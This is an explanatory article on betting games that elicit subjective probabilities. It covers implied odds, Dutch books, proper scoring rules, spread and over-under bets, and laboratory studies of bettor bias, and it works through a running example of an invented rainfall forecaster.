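# Betting games that elicit probabilities: spread bets, over-under thresholds and credit allocation

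## How a bet can show what someone thinks is likely

Betting games that elicit probabilities are forecasting games in which players put credits on outcomes instead of naming a percentage. Credits are points or play money, and the game's payout rule determines their value. In some games a player picks a side of a line. In others she calls "over" or "under" on a threshold, or divides a fixed number of credits among the possible outcomes. Bookmakers' customers place bets like these, and economists use them in the laboratory to find out what their subjects expect. In every version, the organiser infers from the player's bet how likely she thought the outcome was.

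"Likely" here refers to a degree of belief. Many probabilities describe frequencies, such as how often a die lands on six, but plenty of forecasts are about events with no known frequency. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant patient, whose surgeon put the chance of survival at 70%. There were no past cases to count, so the 70% could only express the surgeon's confidence.

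Ana, an invented forecaster, has private beliefs about the number of rainy days next month. She gives 0-4 days a probability of 10%, 5-9 days 40%, 10-14 days 30%, and 15 or more days 20%.

### Odds as the price of a belief

Suppose a bookmaker offers Ana odds of 4 on a month having 10-14 rainy days. Each credit she stakes, or puts at risk, returns 4 credits if she wins, for a profit of 3, and is lost otherwise. She thinks this range is 30% likely, so she expects an average return of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 credits per credit staked, and the bet is worth taking. The same odds on 15 or more rainy days would be a bad deal for her, because she thinks that outcome is 20% likely and would expect an average return of only 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 credits.

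A bet at odds of 4 breaks even when the probability times 4 equals 1, which is at 25%. For any odds, the break-even probability is one divided by the odds, and it is called the implied probability: 50% for odds of 2, 10% for odds of 10. A risk-neutral player, who cares only about her average payoff, expects to gain from a bet only if she thinks the event is more likely than the implied probability.

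Someone who watches Ana take the bet on 10-14 days therefore learns that she puts its probability above 25%, but not that she puts it at 30%. *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) gives an everyday example, in which you win $100 for correctly saying whether you gained or lost weight overnight. Your answer shows which you think is more likely, but not by how much. Finding the actual probability takes several bets at different odds, or a bet in which the player also chooses amounts.

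Commercial odds include a profit for the bookmaker, which has to be removed before the odds can be read as probabilities. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2009) uses William Hill's May 2006 odds on the winner of Group B at the football World Cup: England 1.57, Sweden 3.00, Paraguay 8.00, Trinidad and Tobago 34.00. The reciprocals are 0.64, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.03, which add up to about 1.125, whereas the four teams' probabilities should add up to 1. The extra 0.125 is the house margin, and a bookmaker with a balanced book takes in 1.125 for every 1 it pays out. Dividing each reciprocal by 1.125 removes the margin and gives house probabilities of 57%, 30%, 11% and 3%.

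The margin also makes bets harder to interpret. A punter who gave England a 60% chance would rate the team more highly than the bookmaker did, but she would still be right not to bet, since her expected return would be only 0.60 × 1.57 = 0.94 per unit staked. Her refusal could easily be mistaken for a low opinion of England. Andersen and his co-authors avoided the problem in their experiment by offering odds with no margin, and a game played for credits can do the same.

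### Where the idea comes from

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used bets to define probabilities, not just to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his definition, in which your probability for an event is the rate at which you would swap a sum that depends on the event for a smaller guaranteed sum. Ana's probability of 5-9 rainy days is 40% if she would trade a ticket paying 100 credits in that case for 40 credits in hand, and would as readily make the reverse trade. The definition assumes that she has exactly one such price. People's estimates are often vaguer, so someone might buy the ticket at 35 but sell it only at 45.

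Prices of this kind have to fit together as probabilities do, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey showed why in 1926. Suppose Ana will buy or sell tickets, each paying 100 credits if it wins, at 10 credits for 0-4 rainy days, 40 for 5-9 and 45 for "fewer than 10". An opponent can buy the combined ticket from her for 45 and sell her the two separate ones for 50. If fewer than 10 days turn out rainy, the 100 credits she owes cancel the 100 she collects. If 10 or more do, nobody owes anything. The opponent keeps 5 credits either way. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book, and prices prevent one only if they obey the rules of probability.

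The American statistician Leonard Savage built the idea into a general theory of choice, deriving both beliefs and wants from choices alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces that theory to the betting definition of Ramsey and de Finetti and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on gambles with known chances, which shows how to infer what a person wants from the gambles she prefers. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954, Savage thought it "of great importance" that decisions between acts, and not answers to introspective questions, should settle what a person prefers.

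Game designers also have a practical reason to like bets, because many people find percentages awkward. Andersen and his co-authors showed their subjects both odds and probabilities, remarking that academics seem to find probabilities easier and everyone else finds odds easier. The remark is partly a joke and they give no data for it, but people who run forecasting contests share the hunch. Hagedorn and Smith (2008), in *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette*, wanted to explain the value of a forecast to officials who control budgets and know little about forecast statistics. They compared forecasts through a casino game in which one forecaster sets odds at one divided by her probabilities and a rival bets against her, and they reported the result as an interest rate.

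Lawson (2025) wrote *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal* with students in mind. The WxChallenge is an American weather-forecasting contest with players at more than 150 universities. Entrants name single values for temperature, wind and rain, and cannot express doubt. Lawson thinks earlier attempts to add probabilities failed partly because it was difficult to make them accessible to everyone. He proposes giving each player 100 "confidence credits" to divide. The *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* rejected the paper after mixed reviews, so it is better evidence of a designer's hopes than of players' abilities.

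### A bet depends on what the player wants

The arithmetic above assumes that Ana wants as many credits as possible on average. If she doesn't, she can make the same bet while holding a different belief.

Suppose a bettor runs an open-air café, and a wet month would ruin her. She might take odds of 4 on 15 or more rainy days even if she thinks the chance is only 20%, because the bet pays out when she most needs the money. An observer who ignored the café would conclude that she put the chance above 25%. The forum post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* relays the economics blogger Noah Smith's argument that a bet's value to a bettor depends on what else she owns.

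The prize may also be worth more in some outcomes than in others. Tsakas (2023) states that choices among bets identify a person's beliefs only if the analyst assumes, independently of those choices, that the value the person puts on the prize does not depend on the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the extreme case of a man in Britain who placed a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could not have used the winnings, so he cannot have been betting for the money, whatever he believed about the end of the world. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, treats the dependence of the prize's value on the outcome as the main problem for inferring beliefs from preferences, and distinguishes four forms of it.

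A person's choice of bet also depends on how cautious she is. In his lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, the economist P. J. Healy describes a choice between a bet that pays $100 if an event happens, a bet that pays $100 if it doesn't, and $75 for certain. A risk-neutral person takes the $75 whenever her probability for the event lies between 25% and 75%. A risk-averse person, who accepts a lower average payoff to reduce its variation, may take the $75 even if her probability is 80%. De Finetti proposed keeping the prizes small so that caution has little effect, but Ramsey had already pointed out that people may not bother about small amounts.

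In principle, Ramsey and Savage got round this by working out a person's wants and beliefs together from a large set of choices. Ramsey started from an event that the person thinks is as likely as not and does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Her choices between gambles on the coin show how much she values different prizes, and those prizes can then be used to measure her other beliefs. Healy objects that Savage's version is impractical because it needs the person's entire ranking of possible acts, which would take too many questions.

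Andersen and his co-authors had subjects choose among lotteries with known chances, to estimate each person's attitude to risk. The subjects then bet on events such as whether Donald Rumsfeld would resign as US defence secretary by the end of 2006. The researchers concluded that inferences about belief are fragile, because the analyst has to assume a model of how people handle risk before inferring what they believe. The bets alone cannot determine which model to use.

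### Asking directly, and paying for the answer

Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and describes how economists since the early 1990s have increasingly asked survey respondents to state probabilities. Such an answer is a direct report, meaning a forecaster's plain statement of a probability, whether or not anyone rewards it. Direct reports remove the guesswork about odds and stakes, but an unrewarded respondent has little reason to think hard, and one with something to gain may misstate the probability.

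The reward comes from a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated forecast and the actual outcome into points. Zhang and Ding's *Scoring Rules* shows how a simple formula can go wrong, using the linear rule, which gives a forecaster the probability she assigned to whatever happened. Ana thinks there is a 70% chance of 5 to 14 rainy days. If she reports 70%, she scores 0.7 if the number falls in that range and 0.3 if it doesn't, an average of 0.58. If she reports 100%, she scores 1 or 0, an average of 0.70, so the linear rule rewards her for exaggerating.

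The quadratic score removes that temptation. In the version that Harrison and his co-authors use, the forecaster starts with 1 point and loses the square of the gap between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest 70% now earns Ana 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, an average of 0.79, while a report of 100% still averages 0.70. Misreporting lowers her average score by the square of the distance between what she says and what she believes (here 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so her best report is always her true belief. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if, as here, no other report does as well.

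The guarantee holds for a risk-neutral player. A very cautious one is drawn towards reporting 50%, which pays 0.75 whatever the weather.

Reporting a probability under a scoring rule is a way of betting. Harrison and his co-authors describe a scoring rule as a trade in which the forecaster reports a number and receives a contract. If Ana reports 70%, her contract pays 0.91 if the month has 5 to 14 rainy days and 0.51 if it doesn't. Each number she could have reported comes with a different contract, so she chooses a bet by naming a probability.

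### Three ways to question Ana

One could ask Ana directly for her four percentages. The table shows how to approach the same forecast with each of the three game formats. The half-days in the first two rows rule out ties.

| Format | Question for Ana | Form of her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spread bet | This month had 5 rainy days. Will next month's total beat that by more than 4.5? | One side of the line |
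| Over-under bet | Will next month have over or under 14.5 rainy days? | "Over" or "under" |
| Credit allocation | You have 100 credits. How many do you put on 0-4 days, 5-9 days, 10-14 days, and 15 or more? | Four amounts that add up to 100 |

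## Bets against a spread

"Spread bet" can mean two different wagers. In the sports version, a player picks a side of a line and wins or loses a fixed amount. In the financial version, her gain or loss grows with the distance between the result and the line. Inferring her beliefs requires knowing which version she is playing, because the line at which she is indifferent between the two sides is the median of her probability distribution for the result in the sports version and the mean in the financial version.

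### Picking a side

Bookmakers use a spread to make a lopsided contest worth betting on. *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a basketball game between the Toronto Raptors, who have won 35 of their 50 games, and the Orlando Magic, who have won 15. If the bookmaker makes the Raptors favourites by 10 points, a bet on the Raptors wins only if they win by more than 10. A bet on the Magic wins if the Magic win the game or lose by less than 10. If the Raptors win by exactly 10, the bookmaker returns the stakes.

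Ana's spread bet is on whether next month will beat this month's 5 rainy days by more than 4.5. That would take at least 10 rainy days, so the line is 9.5. She assigns a probability of 10% + 40% = 50% to results below the line and 30% + 20% = 50% to results above it, so she has no reason to prefer either side and 9.5 is her median. If the organiser moved the line to 4.5 days, she would take the upper side with 90% confidence. At 14.5 days, she would take the lower side with 80% confidence.

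A single pick reveals much less than that. Someone who sees Ana take the upper side of 4.5 learns that her median is above 4.5, but would have seen the same pick if she had been only 51% sure. To find her median, the organiser has to move the line until she is indifferent between the two sides. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a market in which the traders move the line themselves. Each bet costs $1 and pays $2 if, say, Al Gore's share of the popular vote is above the line, and the traders bid on the line instead of the price. An even-money bet is fair only if both sides are equally likely, so the line they settle on is the market's median. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that this can differ from the median expectation of the traders.

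In the sports version, an organiser doesn't have to account for Ana's attitude to risk if both sides pay the same. She is choosing between a larger and a smaller chance of the same prize, and cautious and risk-neutral players both prefer the larger chance. Outside interests can still affect a player's choice, so the café owner who dreads a wet month might take the wet side as insurance.

### When the payout grows with the distance

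Suppose Ana can instead "buy" or "sell" next month's rain at a line of 9.5, for 1 credit a day. Buying gains her 2.5 credits if the month has 12 rainy days and loses her 2.5 if it has 7. Selling does the reverse. Her payoff now depends on how far the result is from the line, so she needs a number of days for each of her four ranges. She can use the midpoints 2, 7 and 12 for the first three, but the top range has no obvious midpoint, so the table shows the bet with 17 days for that range and then with 27.

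| Rainy days | Ana's probability | Days assumed | Result of buying at 10 | Days assumed, wetter top range | Result of buying at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-4 | 10% | 2 | −8 | 2 | −10 |
| 5-9 | 40% | 7 | −3 | 7 | −5 |
| 10-14 | 30% | 12 | +2 | 12 | 0 |
| 15 or more | 20% | 17 | +7 | 27 | +15 |
| Average | | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Ana breaks even on average when the line equals her mean, which is 10 days in the first case and 12 in the second. Her median is 9.5 in both, because the median doesn't depend on how far above it a wet month falls.

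With the wetter top range, her best bets in the two games can be on opposite sides of the same line. At a line of 10.5, she should buy in the financial version, for an average gain of 1.5 credits. In the sports version she should take the lower side, because she thinks 11 or more days are less than 50% likely (assuming she gives exactly 10 days some chance). An observer who mistook one game for the other would draw the wrong conclusion from her bet.

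What Wolfers and Zitzewitz call an index contract uses the same arithmetic. It pays $1 for every percentage point of the vote that a candidate wins, so a risk-neutral trader will pay up to $1 for each point in her mean forecast. The University of Iowa ran a similar market on the 1988 presidential election that paid 2.5 cents a point.

Risk aversion matters in this version too. At a line of 13, selling would earn Ana 1 credit on average in the wetter case, but she would have a 20% chance of losing 14. If she refused because of that risk, an organiser who assumed she was risk-neutral would wrongly conclude that her mean was at least 13.

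### Risking 110 to win 100

American bookmakers usually ask a spread bettor to risk 110 to win 100. A winning bet returns 210/110, or about 1.91 per credit staked, so she expects to break even if she gives her side a probability of 110/210, or 52.4%. The two sides' implied probabilities add up to 104.8%, and a bookmaker with equal money on each side keeps 10 of every 220 staked, about 4.5%.

At this price Ana should refuse to bet on her own median line. Whichever side she took, she would win 100 half the time and lose 110 the other half, an average loss of 5. A bettor who is 47.6% to 52.4% sure of one side does best to stay out, so a refusal shows only that her median is near the line. If there is no margin, or if everyone must pick a side, even a player who is 50.5% sure goes with the likelier side.

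Dmochowski (2023), in *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting*, proved that when both sides pay the same, the median of a bettor's beliefs alone determines which side to back. He points out that ordinary regression models estimate the mean, which is the wrong quantity for this choice. Ana would make this mistake if she took the upper side of a sports line of 10.5 because her mean is 12.

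When the two sides pay differently, the same reasoning gives a different point of the distribution. A ticket that costs 1 credit and returns 5 if the month's count is above the line is fair to Ana at 14.5 days, because she gives 15 or more days a 20% chance.

Dmochowski also checked how close real lines come to the median, using 5,412 National Football League games from the 2002 to 2022 seasons. He grouped the games by their line and found that the line explained 86% of the variation in the median winning margin between groups. He estimated that a line even one point above the true median lets someone who bets on the right side earn about 2% of her stake on average, and a two-point error lets her earn 9%.

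### Fans who kept backing the favourite

So far Ana has compared the line with her own median before picking. Real bettors seem to do something else much of the time.

Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011), in *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, ran an experiment in which fans from different parts of the United States wagered more than $20,000 on games over a whole NFL season. The researchers raised the lines, so that each favourite had to win by more than it would need to in a fair bet.

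Raising the lines made the experiment informative. Against an accurate line, a fan who always backs the favourite wins about half her bets, and it is hard to call that a mistake. In one game the New England Patriots were 6.5-point favourites over the Pittsburgh Steelers. Raising that line to, say, 8.5 would have made the Steelers the better bet for anyone who trusted the bookmakers. A wise crowd should therefore have leaned towards underdogs.

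According to the University of Chicago's press summary, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), bettors predicted favourites 89% of the time, even though the lines had been raised too high. Bettors whom the researchers had warned about the raised lines still did so 83% of the time. (The summary doesn't make clear whether these figures are shares of individual bets or shares of games in which most people backed the favourite, which tend to be more extreme.) The warning should have been enough to change their picks, since a fan who knows that the line is too high can pick the better side without any opinion about the teams.

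The fans did not learn from their results either, and their bias towards favourites grew as the season went on. Simmons and his co-authors think this fits the way people explain their own wins and losses, which encourages them to keep following their instincts. Presumably a fan credits her judgement when her favourite beats the line and blames a late fumble when it falls short. The feedback is also weak, because the wrong pick often wins. A favourite might still have a 40% chance of beating a raised line.

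The crowd did much better when asked to estimate the difference in points between the two teams. Its predictions were then unbiased and wiser. Each estimate implies a pick. If the Patriots are favored by 8.5 points, a fan who expects them to win by 5 has in effect chosen the Steelers, even if she would have said "Patriots" when asked to choose.

*How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, a Data Colada blog post by Simmons about a contest at the Wharton business school, explains the gap. He thinks a bettor's first impression answers an easier question, who will win the game. The favourite usually will, and people rarely talk themselves out of a first impression. Knowing this, he let a statistical model make all 239 of his predictions and won the contest. Every one of his colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs.

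Ana could make the same mistake. This month had 5 rainy days, and she thinks next month will probably be wetter. If she considers only whether it will be wetter, she will say "over" to a margin of 4.5 without noticing that she thinks "over" has a 50% chance. She might even say "over" to a margin of 9.5, which she would give a 20% chance if she worked it out.

In 2006, Simmons and Nelson had people set their own spreads and then bet against them. According to Walker and colleagues, people who were confident about the winner tended to choose the favourite even against the spread they had set. If that spread had been their median estimate of the winning margin, they should have had no preference. Either the spread they set or the side they picked was a poor guide to what they believed, and the results from the NFL season suggest that it was the pick.

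Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, measured a crowd's wisdom by how much smaller its expected error is than an individual member's. A crowd with a shared bias can still be wise by this measure, because averaging cancels some of the members' separate errors even when the bias remains.

### Quick answers and confident ones

If first impressions drive these picks, the bias should be strongest in games where the impression comes quickly. Walker and colleagues tested this on 44 National Basketball Association (NBA) games from February 2015. They recruited 330 people online and kept the 248 who correctly answered two questions about how a spread works. Each person saw 11 games between unnamed teams, with only the teams' records and their average points scored and allowed. The researchers calculated their own lines from these statistics so that the lines would not reflect information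 the participants lacked, such as a star's injury. On separate screens, in random order, the participants said which team would win each game and which would win against the spread, and rated their confidence from 1 to 9.

Participants picked the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time. Most of them did so in 34 of the 44 games (77%), so counting games by majority makes a moderate lean look larger. Favourites beat the spread in 26 of the 44 games, but they were no more likely to do so when more participants backed them (the correlation was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero), so the lean is little evidence of good judgement.

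People felt more confident about games in which they named the winner faster (response time and confidence had a correlation of −0.47). They also backed the favourite against the spread more often in those games (a correlation of −0.36 between response time and favourite picks, excluding cases where someone expected the underdog to win outright). Speed still predicted the picks when the researchers controlled for confidence and the size of the line, though adding confidence cut its coefficient by about half.

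This is weaker support for the first-impression account than the NFL experiment provides. The researchers observed response times without manipulating them, so they cannot say that speed caused anything. The link was also clearer between games than within people. Within each participant's own answers, the effect of speed was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for how others had picked on the same games. Perhaps some matchups look easy to everybody. The participants also earned a flat $1, so they had less reason to reconsider their picks than fans betting on a season.

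Fewer people backed the favourite when the spread was larger (−0.43). Their picks therefore carried some information about how they weighed the spread, mixed with a good deal about who they thought would win.

### What a crowd's split measures

Organisers and broadcasters like to report the split, as in "70% of players took the over", which measures how many players favour the over, not how likely they think it is. All of them could take the over while being only 51% sure of it. Suppose 100 players face Ana's line of 9.5 days and 70 take the over. If each compared the line with her own median, those 70 have medians above 9.5 and could each put the probability of the over anywhere from 50% to 100%. The other 30 could each put it anywhere from 0% to 50%. The average probability in the group could therefore be as low as 0.70 × 50% = 35%, or as high as 70% + 0.30 × 50% = 85%.

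The share of money on each side is a less accurate count of opinions than the share of bets, because large bettors count for more than small ones. People who think the two sides are about equally likely should be missing from both, since neither bet is worth making at the usual price.

Simmons writes in his Data Colada post that oddsmakers mainly try to be accurate, and denies the common belief that they set the line so that half the money falls on each side. Walker and colleagues think bookmakers aim for profit, and cite a study of three NBA seasons in which bettors put more money on favourites although underdogs beat the spread 50.7% of the time. On either account, the line need not be a money-weighted median of bettors' predictions.

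Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, shows that the share of money bet on a side can differ greatly from that side's probability of winning the bet. He collected prices and bet shares for 1,139 Major League Baseball games at a large North American bookmaker. The line in these bets is always 1.5 runs and the payouts vary, so the prices give a probability for each side once he removes the bookmaker's margin. The favourite's share of the money was 24 to 30 percentage points higher than its probability. The prices looked accurate. On average they overstated the home side's probability by about half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, though a sample of this size cannot rule out a bias of a few points.

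When Dmochowski separated games with a home favourite from games with an away favourite, the split of the money had no detectable connection with which side won the bet in either group. In the pooled games, the home side had attracted 56.4% of the money when it lost the bet and 50.6% when it won, so the split seemed to predict the results in reverse. This pattern arose because home favourites drew more of the money than home underdogs did and also lost against the line more often.

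He also tracked prices and the money bet on each side, hour by hour before each game. When the bookmaker raised the home side's implied probability by one point, the home side's share of the money fell by about 0.2 points over the next few hours. Shifts in the betting money did not lead to price changes.

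## Over-under thresholds and other ladders of bets

A single line shows at most which side of it a player's median lies on. Several lines can show much more of her distribution if the organiser knows the probability she gives "over" at each one. For example, Ana gives "over" a 90% chance at 4.5 days, 50% at 9.5 and 20% at 14.5. A total over 4.5 but not over 9.5 must be 5-9 days, so she gives that range a probability of 90% − 50% = 40%. The other ranges follow in the same way.

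| Rainy days | Subtraction | Ana's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0-4 | 100% − 90% | 10% |
| 5-9 | 90% − 50% | 40% |
| 10-14 | 50% − 20% | 30% |
| 15 or more | 20% − 0% | 20% |

At even money, a plain "over" or "under" shows only whether Ana puts the chance of "over" above or below 50%, not the percentage itself. A forecaster who gave "over" 55%, 50% and 45% at the same thresholds would answer exactly as Ana does, even though that forecaster thinks 0-4 days is 45% likely and Ana thinks it is 10% likely.

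More even-money thresholds would determine the two forecasters' shared median but would never distinguish between their forecasts. To distinguish between them, a game has to vary the odds at each threshold, or change the terms of the bet and find the threshold at which the player is indifferent.

### Nine bookmakers and one event

Andersen and colleagues vary the odds by having a player bet on the same event with nine bookmakers. The first bookmaker's house probability for the event is 10%, the second's is 20%, and so on up to 90%. The player must place one fixed stake with each bookmaker, either on the event or against it, and knows that only one of the nine bets will count.

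Suppose she thinks the event is 75% likely. The bookmaker at 70% returns 1/0.7 = 1.43 credits for each credit bet on the event and 1/0.3 = 3.33 for each credit bet against it. Her average return per credit is 0.75 × 1.43 = 1.07 if she bets on the event and 0.25 × 3.33 = 0.83 if she bets against it, so she bets on it. With the bookmaker at 80%, the average returns are 0.94 for the event and 1.25 against it, so she bets against it. She bets on the event whenever she thinks it is more likely than the bookmaker does.

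| House probability | Return on the event | Return against it | Her better bet | Average profit per credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.00 | 1.11 | On | 6.50 |
| 20% | 5.00 | 1.25 | On | 2.75 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 1.43 | On | 1.50 |
| 40% | 2.50 | 1.67 | On | 0.88 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | On | 0.50 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.50 | On | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.43 | 3.33 | On | 0.07 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5.00 | Against | 0.25 |
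| 90% | 1.11 | 10.00 | Against | 1.50 |

The organiser can infer from where she switches that her probability is between 70% and 80%. The profits add up to 14.20, so she can expect 1.58 per credit staked if each bookmaker is equally likely to be the one that counts. Most of that comes from the rows where the right bet is obvious. Taking the wrong side at 70% would lower her expected profit on that row by only 0.24, and the row has a one in nine chance of counting, so she has little reason to worry about exactly where to switch.

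Making only one bet count stops players from using one of the nine bets to hedge another. Suppose bets with two bookmakers, whose house probabilities were 40% and 75%, both counted. A player who thought the event 80% likely should back it with both. A cautious player might instead bet against it with the second bookmaker to be sure of collecting something, and she would look as if her belief were below 75%. Andersen and his co-authors also see a use for more elaborate ladders, in which an organiser varies the stakes and caps the bets with each bookmaker to approximate the quadratic score.

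Twenty-five students at the University of Central Florida took part in a test of the simple version. Each had $10 to bet with each bookmaker and could not move money from one bookmaker to another. The roll of a die decided which bet counted. One student bet that Donald Rumsfeld would resign whatever the odds. The next three students switched sides between 50% and 60%, between 40% and 50%, and between 30% and 40%, respectively.

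If all the students were risk-neutral, their average beliefs were 54% for Rumsfeld's resignation, 50% for Tiger Woods to win the 2006 US Open golf championship and 46% for Brazil to win that year's football World Cup. The 50% for Woods looks high for one golfer against a full field. Confusion may account for some of it, because students who switched at random would have switched near the middle of the ladder on average. Risk aversion can also distort the estimates, because the two sides of each bet pay different amounts. A moderately risk-averse player with a 75% belief would back the event with all nine bookmakers and seem at least 90% sure.

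Finding Ana's whole distribution this way takes 27 bets, nine at each of her three thresholds. Her beliefs exactly match house probabilities, so suppose she takes the "over" whenever she is indifferent. Her choices then show that her probability of "over" is between 90% and 100% at 4.5 days, between 50% and 60% at 9.5, and between 20% and 30% at 14.5.

Subtracting one of these bracketed probabilities from another gives a wider bracket. The probability of 5-9 days could be as low as 90% − 60% = 30% or as high as 100% − 50% = 50%, and the probability of 10-14 days could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. Using nineteen bookmakers at 5-point intervals would halve the width of the brackets but require 57 bets.

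### Moving the threshold

The organiser can instead keep the two sides' prizes equal and move the threshold until the player has no preference. With Ana, the organiser might start at 15.5 days, where she says "under". She then says "over" at 7.5 and "under" at 11.5 (assuming she gives 10 or 11 days some chance). At 9.5 she has no preference, so the organiser has found her median in four questions.

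The game can then split each half again. Would she rather win the prize if the month has 0-6 rainy days, or if it has 7-9? Neither bet pays if the total is 10 or more. If she spreads the probability within each range evenly over its days, she gives these two ranges 26% and 24%, which is as close to equal as whole days allow. The upper half splits into 10-13 days, at 24%, and 14 or more, at 26%. Another round would split these four ranges into eight, each with roughly an eighth of the probability.

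Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, calls two events exchangeable if a person doesn't mind swapping what she would win on one for what she would win on the other. She must then think them equally likely. If exactly one of them must happen, she gives each a probability of one half.

People often prefer to bet on things they know something about, but this preference did not distort the probabilities Baillon obtained with this method in his experiment. Someone who dislikes betting on the weather in an unfamiliar city might take a sure sum over a good bet on rain there, and so seem to think rain unlikely. If she chooses instead between two bets on that city's weather, her dislike applies to both and cancels out.

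Each question in this search depends on the previous answer, so one mistake affects every later figure. If Ana carelessly gives 12.5 as her median, the game will split the wrong halves.

A player who sees how the questions are linked can also gain by misreporting which side she thinks likelier. Suppose a game asks a player to bet over or under 9.5 days, then to bet on one half of the side she picked, and pays 100 credits if one of her two bets, drawn at random, wins. Consider a player who expects slightly more rain than Ana and gives the four ranges 8%, 40%, 32% and 20%. Her honest first answer is "over", which has a 52% chance of winning. She must then choose between 10-14 days and 15 or more, and the better bet has a 32% chance, so her average chance of being paid is 42%. If she says "under" instead, her first bet has a 48% chance, but she can then back 5-9 days at 40%, which raises her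 average to 44%.

Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw tested this worry in a laboratory experiment, described in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*. They hypothesized that people who knew the questions were chained would answer strategically and so give invalid probabilities, while people who did not know would state their real beliefs. Hiding the chain is an unreliable solution when people play the game more than once.

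### Bets that do not depend on earlier answers

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, avoid chaining by setting the ranges in advance. In December 2012 they asked 82 students at Erasmus University in Rotterdam about the temperature there and in New York at 2 pm on 15 January. The first question looks for the point between −50 and +50 degrees Celsius at which the student is indifferent between betting on the range below it and the range above it. The second and third questions do the same for temperatures below and above zero, whatever the student's first answer.

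The second and third answers measure how spread out her beliefs are, because she must think there is exactly a 50% chance that the temperature will fall between them. For example, with a fixed point of 4.5 rainy days, Ana puts 10% of her probability below it and 90% above it. The lower dividing point splits the 10% in half and the upper one splits the 90% in half, so the probability between them is 5% + 45% = 50%. A different fixed point would change the two parts but not their sum.

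For Rotterdam, the students' answers averaged −3.7 and 4.9 degrees, with a median of 2.6. For New York, they averaged −5.0 and 4.7, with a median of 0.2. Three points do not determine a whole distribution, so the researchers fitted a beta distribution, which can take many shapes over a bounded range.

Each question was a list of nine choices with a rising threshold. The computer filled in the first and last rows, where one of the two ranges had shrunk to nothing, and left seven for the student. If she chose the lower range at one threshold, the computer chose it for her at every higher one. The researchers estimated her switching point as the midpoint of the interval where she switched. Including the study's many other questions, each student made 364 choices, one of which counted for a prize of up to €50.

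The answers were fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the median question, the average moved from 2.6 to 3.1 degrees for Rotterdam and from 0.2 to 0.0 for New York. Cutting the prize from €50 to €10 also made little difference, as expected when both sides pay the same. Students had substantially lower error rates when comparing two ranges than when weighing a bet against a sure sum.

Independent either-or bets like these are the basis of the bet-based method. Grapow's 2026 implementation uses 39 or 78 choices to elicit what Ana could state in four percentages.

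### Guesses with unequal penalties

A single question can elicit other points of a distribution if the penalty for being wrong is larger in one direction than in the other. People often make forecasts like this. Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, give the example of someone who expects a project to take 10 days. She would say 12 if finishing late were worse than finishing early, and 8 if the reverse were true.

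If a player loses *a* credits for each day of underestimation and *b* for each day of overestimation, raising a guess by one day saves *a* credits if the result is higher than the guess and loses *b* otherwise. At the best guess, the expected saving equals the expected loss, so the probability of a result at or below it is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Equal penalties make this probability 1/2, so the best guess is the median. The probability is 1/4 if overestimates are penalized three times as heavily as underestimates, and 3/4 if underestimates are penalized three times as heavily.

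If Ana spreads each range's probability evenly over its days, her best guesses under these three sets of penalties are 6 days, 9 or 10 days, and 14 days. These are her lower quartile, median and upper quartile, which the organiser has learned without anyone mentioning a probability.

Each guess starts with an endowment of credits, from which penalties are deducted. In Eyting and Schmidt's scheme, a guess cannot score below zero. If the endowment is too small, Ana loses no more for a very large error than for a moderate one, so she can ignore the extremes and move her outer guesses towards the most likely results. Eyting and Schmidt recommend an endowment at least as large as the distance between her two quartiles. They reward guesses with chances of winning a fixed prize, so that caution does not distort the guesses.

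They compared these guesses with typed percentages for four fixed ranges in an experiment with 282 people at a Frankfurt laboratory. Participants forecast five things, including the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. They then received either a weak or a strong hint and forecast again. Those who made guesses took 25% less time on the first forecast, though they entered three numbers rather than four. By the last forecast the gap had shrunk to 11% and could have been due to chance. The guessers also reported feeling less insecure.

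Neither method was always more accurate. Guesses were less accurate when people counted dots, but they improved more after a strong hint. The strong hint also made guesses match people's later decisions more closely when the researchers offered to sell them the uncertain result at a stated price.

Guesses work better than fixed thresholds when players' beliefs differ widely. Eyting and Schmidt imagine a survey about changes in earnings with thresholds at −12%, −6%, 0%, 6% and 12%. Someone sure of a rise of more than 12% answers "over" to every threshold, which reveals almost nothing about how large a rise she expects. The rainfall thresholds that suit Ana would fail in the same way for a forecaster in a monsoon climate. A player's own guesses fall where her beliefs are, although they cannot show how far the tails extend beyond the outermost guess.

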